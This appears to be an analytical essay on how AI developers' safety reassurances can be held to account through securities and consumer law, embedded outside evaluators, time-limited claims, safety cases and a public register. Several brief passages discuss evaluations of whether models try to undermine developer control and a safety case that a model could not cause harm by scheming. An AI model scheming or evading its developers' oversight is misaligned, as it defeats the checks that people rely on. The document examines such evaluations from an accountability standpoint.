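No penalty over a frontier developer's safety claims seems to have been publicly announced under any of these laws. Their maximum penalties differ widely. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, or roughly $1 million every five minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

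### What can a company tell investors?

Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company is generally not liable to investors for a forecast that turns out wrong if it identified the statement as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go differently. General warnings that could appear in any company's documents usually don't count. Even without good warnings, investors have to prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false.

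Suppose a listed AI company writes, "Our models are below the threshold, and we expect them to cross it next year." The law can protect the second claim as a forecast, but no warning about the future will protect the first, because it describes the present.

The company might try to make the first half safer by adding "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that wrote "we believe our models cannot automate AI research" could therefore be liable if it didn't mention that its tests could no longer rule this out.

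A warning can also mislead. The federal appeals court for California and other western states has allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook for warning that something might happen when, according to the investors, it already had. An AI company would face the same problem if it warned that its models "may one day" be dangerous after its own tests had shown they already were.

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was heading for an initial public offering. The 1995 act does not protect forecasts made in connection with such an offering, though judges apply an older doctrine that gives some protection to forecasts accompanied by specific warnings. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company knew it was false, so Anthropic has a strong reason to be careful about any claim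 there that AI is not yet dangerous.

Investors who sue generally need to have lost money on their shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces federal securities law, can act against a misleading statement without proving that anyone lost money, and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate fraud. But securities law covers only false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, so a reassurance that endangers the public without affecting the company's value could fall outside it.

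### What if a company just says "safe"?

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed a similar lawsuit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

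These cases test what happens when a reassurance has no qualifier, though they do not concern catastrophic risk. An unqualified claim that a product is safe covers every user and every kind of harm. The states can therefore try to show that ChatGPT was already harming people when OpenAI described it as safe, and that OpenAI's descriptions would have misled an ordinary customer. They don't have to show that the claim became false later.

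OpenAI may argue that it was expressing a general opinion, or that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, just as it doesn't for cars and medicines. The courts had not settled the matter by early December. The states can point to particular people who they say were harmed, an advantage they would lack in a case about biological weapons. A false assurance that AI cannot yet help someone make such a weapon may hurt nobody for years, and by the time it does, a lawsuit will be of little use.

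### Who sees the evidence, and who can block it?

Prosecutors usually get involved after something has gone wrong. An outside reviewer can check a reassurance earlier, if the company provides the evidence and lets the reviewer publish the findings.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claim about automated research, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR reports that Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, although the review found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

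Vetoes can distort the public record even if companies use them only occasionally. Suppose reviewers examine 100 claims and criticise 20, and companies block half of the critical reviews. The public sees 80 favourable reviews and 10 critical ones, so reviewers appear to object to 11 percent of claims instead of 20 percent.

METR secured better terms for its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own information or withdraw without anyone being told. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It wrote that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

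In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so outsiders will examine it and report their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

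OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations the following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in some detail.

| Review | What the reviewers see | What they may publish | What the company can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February claim | Internal documents, survey questions and summaries of follow-up conversations | A full review | Anything, though it blocked nothing |
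| METR on four companies | Their most capable internal models and other private information | A report on the industry | Its own private information |
| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Its risk assessments | Certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed |
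| Transluce inside OpenAI | A few models and internal tests of how models behave, for six weeks | A report on released models | Private information, and all results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will check whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. The staff can use what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it themselves. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

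The restriction on Transluce matters most for reassurances. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they are not allowed to publish results about such models. If OpenAI said none of its models was dangerous yet and Transluce found that an internal one was, the public would not learn this from Transluce. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would find out, because it receives the unredacted findings.

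Of the other two organisations, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators employee-level access.

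Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

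### Is a reviewer inside the company still independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

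METR does have one kind of independence that auditors lack, because it takes no payment for its assessments. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. It also counts in METR's favour that it criticised the evidence for Anthropic's February claim while Anthropic still had a veto.

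A more recent case shows the value and limits of this access. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold it had set for this danger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

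The public claim may well have been true, but readers could not tell from "not yet" that the company might be within 2 percent of its threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. SB 53 would probably not have helped, because faster research is not in itself one of the catastrophic risks the law covers, and Anthropic could argue that its wording was reasonable.

Readers still can't properly check METR's conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could describe in general terms what was missing. The public therefore has to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic alone but not as good as seeing the evidence.

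Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must have outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire their auditors before they know all the standards they have to meet. The accord is voluntary, and the deadlines do not determine what the auditors may see or publish.

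OpenAI believes its four agreements fulfill its commitment under the accord. If the government agrees, a company could meet the deadline without letting an auditor check its claims about biological weapons or hacking, because OpenAI's first assessments cover whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't.

### Does liability reward vague wording?

A developer can avoid making false statements by saying nothing, and is unlikely to make one by saying only "we take these risks seriously." A cautious lawyer might therefore remove every date, number and ending condition from a safety claim, though outsiders need these details to check it. The duty to follow a published framework also tempts developers to promise less. OpenAI's appeal to ambiguous wording suggests that a vague framework can help a developer in a dispute.

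The law requires developers to disclose some information. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish its approach to thresholds and summarise its test results, and a signatory to the EU code has to estimate dates. These duties do not cover interviews or social media posts, so companies can stop discussing the subject there. Vague wording still carries some legal risk, because California bans misleading statements as well as false ones.

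The fear of liability may also be exaggerated. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is too small to have much effect on how OpenAI or Anthropic words its claims. But that also makes the law a weak deterrent against careless claims. Larger penalties, such as the EU's, would make the objection more serious.

The law can give precise claims more protection than vague ones. Securities law already does this for forecasts, where a specific warning protects a company but a generic one usually doesn't. California's courts could apply the good-faith exception in a similar way. A developer that named the model, the test and the date would find it easier to show that its claim was reasonable than one that wrote only that its models were safe. No court seems to have decided this yet, and companies may not want to be the first to test it. New York's regulator could reduce that uncertainty by writing the protection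 into its rules.

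## What would a checkable reassurance look like?

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold for hacking and that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It treated a model as High 79 days later, so the forecast was right. But readers in November did not know what result to watch for or when to stop relying on the claim, even though OpenAI already had most of the information they needed.

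### OpenAI's claim, rewritten

The table goes through the seven parts of a complete claim.

| Part | What OpenAI published | What a checkable version would add |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Every OpenAI model, including unreleased ones |
| Harm | Large-scale hacking | Nothing |
| Threshold | A definition of High in words, with no cut-off scores | A named test and a score |
| Evidence | Three tests of its own, and Irregular's results | The exact version of the test |
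| Period of validity | "The near future" | A date and a probability |
| Ending condition | None | A result that would end the claim |
| What happens next | Stronger safeguards once a model is High | A responsible person, and a default if nobody renews the claim |

Of OpenAI's three tests, the simulated networks come closest to a real attack. Among those for which OpenAI gave its results, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed outright only on Medium Command and Control, in which the model has to reach a computer through an unreliable connection and then take control of it. That makes this network an obvious tripwire. OpenAI could have written something like this, in which everything except the test results is invented:

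> As of 18 November 2025, no OpenAI model, released or unreleased, has reached our High threshold for hacking. Our best, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, passed six of the eight networks in our November test set and failed Medium Command and Control on all 16 attempts. We will withdraw this statement if any of our models passes that network. We think there is a 60 percent chance that one will by 31 March 2026, when the statement expires. The chair of our Safety Advisory Group, named below, is responsible for renewing or withdrawing it. If nobody has renewed it by then, we will treat our newest model as High.

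OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised the company's leadership against a High rating and recommended harder hacking tests and faster work on safeguards. But the system card doesn't name anyone who would have to answer for the claim later.

### What readers would have learned by February

On 18 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and repeated its forecast word for word. The new model also passed six of the eight November networks and failed Medium Command and Control, so the rewritten statement would still have stood. But OpenAI would have had to update its probability. A 60 percent chance of crossing within 133 days is a 40 percent chance of getting through all of them without crossing. If the daily chance stays the same, then after 30 uneventful days the chance of crossing in the remaining 103 is

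1 − 0.4^(103/133) ≈ 0.51

The passage of time alone should have lowered the estimate to 51 percent. If OpenAI had written 70 percent instead, readers would have known that it had seen something that made the threshold look closer.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed Medium Command and Control. That pass would have ended the statement at least 54 days before its expiry date, with no need to argue about whether 79 days counts as "near". Because the statement covers unreleased models, OpenAI would have had to withdraw it as soon as its own tests showed the pass, presumably before the release.

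The obvious weakness of this back-test is that anyone choosing the tripwire now knows which network GPT-5.3-Codex went on to pass. Other reasonable choices would have worked less well. If OpenAI had required a model to pass all eight networks, the statement would still have held after February, because GPT-5.3-Codex failed one called Leaked Token. A percentage threshold would have been worse, because OpenAI kept adding networks to the set.

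| Networks in the set | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from November | 6 (75%) | 6 (75%) | 7 (88%) |
| Eleven from December | 9 (82%) | 8 (73%) | 10 (91%) |
| Fifteen from February | 9 (60%) | 8 (53%) | 12 (80%) |

If the tripwire had been "80 percent of our simulated networks", GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been below it in November, above it in December and below it again in February, without any change to the model. The statement therefore has to specify the version of the test. Even that may not be enough, because OpenAI repaired one of the networks, Leaked Token, after finding an unintended weakness in it. The text of the February card lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as having solved that network, but the table lists GPT-5.2-Codex.

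### "Not an immediate threat to the public"

A reassurance is harder to check when the people giving it can't describe the danger. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies said these "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

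The companies did say that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They also brought forward their own switch to those standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This suggests that they don't want to rely on the old algorithms for much longer, though it isn't an expiry date.

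| Part | What the companies said | What they could probably add safely |
|---|---|---|
| System | Some cryptography now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Nothing |
| Harm | A "threat to the public" | Whether this includes messages that spies record now and decrypt later |
| Threshold | "Immediate" | A meaning, such as "within six months" |
| Evidence | Secret | Which outside experts have checked it |
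| Period of validity | None | The date of the next review |
| Ending condition | None | For example, signs that someone else has found the weaknesses |
| What happens next | Everyone should switch to the new standards | Who would withdraw the reassurance, and how |

The missing definition of "immediate" matters because officials described the same danger differently. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes three US agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That could be true even if a few governments could already carry out an attack, but such an attack would contradict the view of Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, that "there is no immediate threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that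 Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, and expected it to remain "the domain of national security" and out of criminals' reach. The NCSC kept its existing deadline for the most important systems, the end of 2030.

The companies have a good reason to withhold the rest. Naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, and revealing how long the discoveries took would let them guess how hard the work would be to repeat. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

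But secrecy has drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that nobody has said whether the discoveries weaken the algorithms or break them completely, and that "increasingly dire speculation" filled the gap. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of it. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both of the main methods of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes important systems down.

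In July 2026, Anthropic had been able to say much more about other weaknesses. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the two algorithms, HAWK and a reduced version of AES, and said that the attacks did not currently affect any production systems. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, outsiders could easily check the attack on HAWK because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can see whether the code recovers the keys. The AES attack is only a speed-up, which is harder to verify.

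Researchers can also prove that they have made a discovery while keeping it secret. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, published in March 2026, withholds its design for part of an attack by a future quantum computer. It includes a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the design exists and works, tested on 9,000 random inputs. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to do something similar, though a proof of this kind usually reveals which algorithm it concerns. It could also show that a weakness is real without supporting the reassuring part of their statement, that nobody is able to exploit it.

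It is unclear who would withdraw the reassurance if it stopped being true. Whitehouse referred questions about the discovery to the NSA. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at future findings. If the report is correct, the companies may not be free to tell the public that the threat has become immediate.

### A safety case that expects to be reopened

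The rewritten OpenAI statement has one ending condition. A safety case can have one for every assumption in its argument.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers typically use them to approve a system at the design stage. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) points out that the system then changes in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which works through an example from aviation, proposes keeping the safety case up to date for as long as the system is in service. AI needs such updates more than most technologies do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company using someone else's model may find that it has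 changed without notice.

A simple version for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might work like this:

1. **Claim:** The model is below High for hacking.
2. **Argument:** In the past incidents that OpenAI analysed, causing severe harm took three skills, which were finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack, and doing both consistently. The model lacks at least the third.
3. **Evidence:** It made too many mistakes on the web-application test.
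4. **Assumptions:** Future attacks will need the same skills, and the testers drew out everything the model could do.
5. **Monitoring:** Someone watches for evidence against each assumption. If a new tool makes the model much more consistent, the second assumption fails and OpenAI has to reopen the case.

Writing the assumptions down also exposes weak ones. Irregular had not fully used compaction, which helps a model work longer, so the second assumption was already doubtful when OpenAI published the card.

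Google DeepMind has published a case of this kind, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clarity, but in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) they asked DeepMind to state and justify how long the case would remain valid, and to explain "what observed behavior would result in it becoming invalid". They considered this especially important because some abilities that would undermine the case, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so DeepMind would be working to improve them.

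The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's assumption that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. They replied that in 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. They could make this objection only because DeepMind had stated the assumption.

The more assumptions a claim depends on, the less time it is likely to stay valid. If it depends on ten, and each independently has a 98 percent chance of holding for six months, the chance that at least one fails is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). An author who finds this too high can shorten the period or find an argument that depends on fewer assumptions.

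### Twelve months in business

Auditors have been making time-limited reassurances for decades. Under international standards, an auditor must evaluate whether a company can stay in business for at least twelve months, and must disclose any serious doubt in the audit report. The company can't choose a shorter period to leave out trouble it expects near the end. In Britain, the partner responsible signs the report in their own name.

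Auditors have a mediocre record of warning that companies may fail. A 2013 research review by Carson and colleagues found that US auditors had given no warning about 40 to 50 percent of the companies that went bankrupt, and that 80 to 90 percent of the companies they did warn about survived the following year.

These judgements are still informative. Suppose ten in 1,000 companies fail in a year, auditors warn about five of those ten, and 85 percent of the companies they warn about survive. The auditors then warned about 33 companies (5 ÷ 0.15), and five of the other 967 fail. The risk of failure is therefore 15 percent for a company with a warning and about 0.5 percent for one with a clean report, compared with 1 percent overall. AI developers have much less experience of judging danger than auditors have of judging solvency, so a clean report from a developer is probably less informative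 than one from an auditor.

### When "normal" was the wrong word

Volcanologists publish alert levels, usually on a scale of four or five steps, and revise them as conditions change. Japan's Mount Ontake was at the lowest level, labelled "normal", when it erupted on 27 September 2014. The summit was crowded with hikers, and 63 people were left dead or missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency had recorded more small earthquakes than usual about two weeks earlier but had not raised the level. The following year, it replaced "normal" with a reminder that the volcano is active. Readers could likewise mistake "below High" for "safe".

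Even a correct alert can fail to protect people. New Zealand's monitors raised the alert level for Whakaari, also called White Island, three weeks before it erupted in December 2019. Tour companies kept taking visitors there, and 22 people died. The alert level described the volcano's condition but didn't require anyone to stop the tours. This is why the rewritten OpenAI statement includes a default.

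Volcanic alert levels are not very accurate either. Winson and colleagues examined the levels that observatories had set before eruptions between 1990 and 2013. Only about one in five accurately reflected the danger, or about three in ten for larger eruptions. Volcanologists can at least measure the ground directly, and they don't have to assess a more powerful new system every few months, as AI evaluators do.

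### A public register

Lee and colleagues propose a registry in which government bodies could store verified safety cases, compare systems and trace changes. A similar registry of reassurances would cover much shorter claims, most of which are not supported by a safety case.

The register's editors should enter every claim about serious danger that appears in a system card, risk report or official announcement from a fixed list of developers and government bodies. If companies chose the entries, they would leave out the claims they were least sure of. Each entry would quote the claim exactly and fill in the seven parts, along with any probability and the person responsible. Anything the author left out would be marked "not stated", and the author would have two weeks to supply it. After that, nobody could edit the entry, and a revised claim would get a new entry linked to the old one.

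Two scorers who take no money from the author would judge each claim separately when it expires or its ending condition occurs. They would use the four outcomes, from "held" to "replaced", and a fifth, "cannot be scored", for claims that are too vague. For a claim with no date, they could record once a year whether it had held so far.

If the scorers disagreed or the author objected, each side would choose one panel member, and those two would choose a third. The panel could use only the claim's wording and the test rules as they stood when the author made the claim. It could also declare that a claim has no result, which might have been fairest for a bet on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

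Secret evidence could go into a sealed entry. The company would publish a digital fingerprint of a confidential document. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes a word of the document. Once the danger has passed, the company could release the document, and anyone could check what it had known in December 2026. A university might be a better host for the entries than a government agency, because governments make these claims too.

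### How the design could fail

A company that wants to keep its reassurance has an incentive to get a low score on the named test. It can do this without cheating by running the model fewer times, giving it worse tools, or letting it refuse questions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in one of OpenAI's biology tests, which a careless scorer could mistake for ignorance. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A checkable statement should include such a rule and let an outsider repeat the test with better tools.

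Publishing some tests would reveal dangerous information, especially in biology, where a detailed description of what a model failed to do could help someone plan around those failures. Sealing the entries reduces this problem, but the public must then trust whoever has seen the contents. The expiry date, the responsible person and the default reveal nothing dangerous. Attackers would also learn from a withdrawal that something had changed, as they would from any warning.

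Expiry dates will also produce false alarms. If OpenAI had forgotten to renew its statement, it would have had to treat its newest model as High even if the model was harmless. When OpenAI did apply its High safeguards in February, it sent some risky requests to a weaker model and made heavy users of advanced hacking functions prove their identity. Such measures inconvenience people who defend networks, but much less than a ban would. An expired claim should be marked "unknown" rather than "dangerous", because people who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them.

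The most serious objection is that an exact score can measure the wrong thing. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 percent and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking only 47 percent. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, the older model did better, succeeding 100 percent of the time to GPT-5.3-Codex's 86 percent. Irregular used different software to run the two models, which may explain some of the difference. But a tripwire based on Irregular's test could have ended OpenAI's claim one model earlier. One based on Irregular's harder CyScenarioBench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing, would not have ended it in February. The statement should therefore name a second test, run by someone else, and commit the author to explaining any disagreement between the two.
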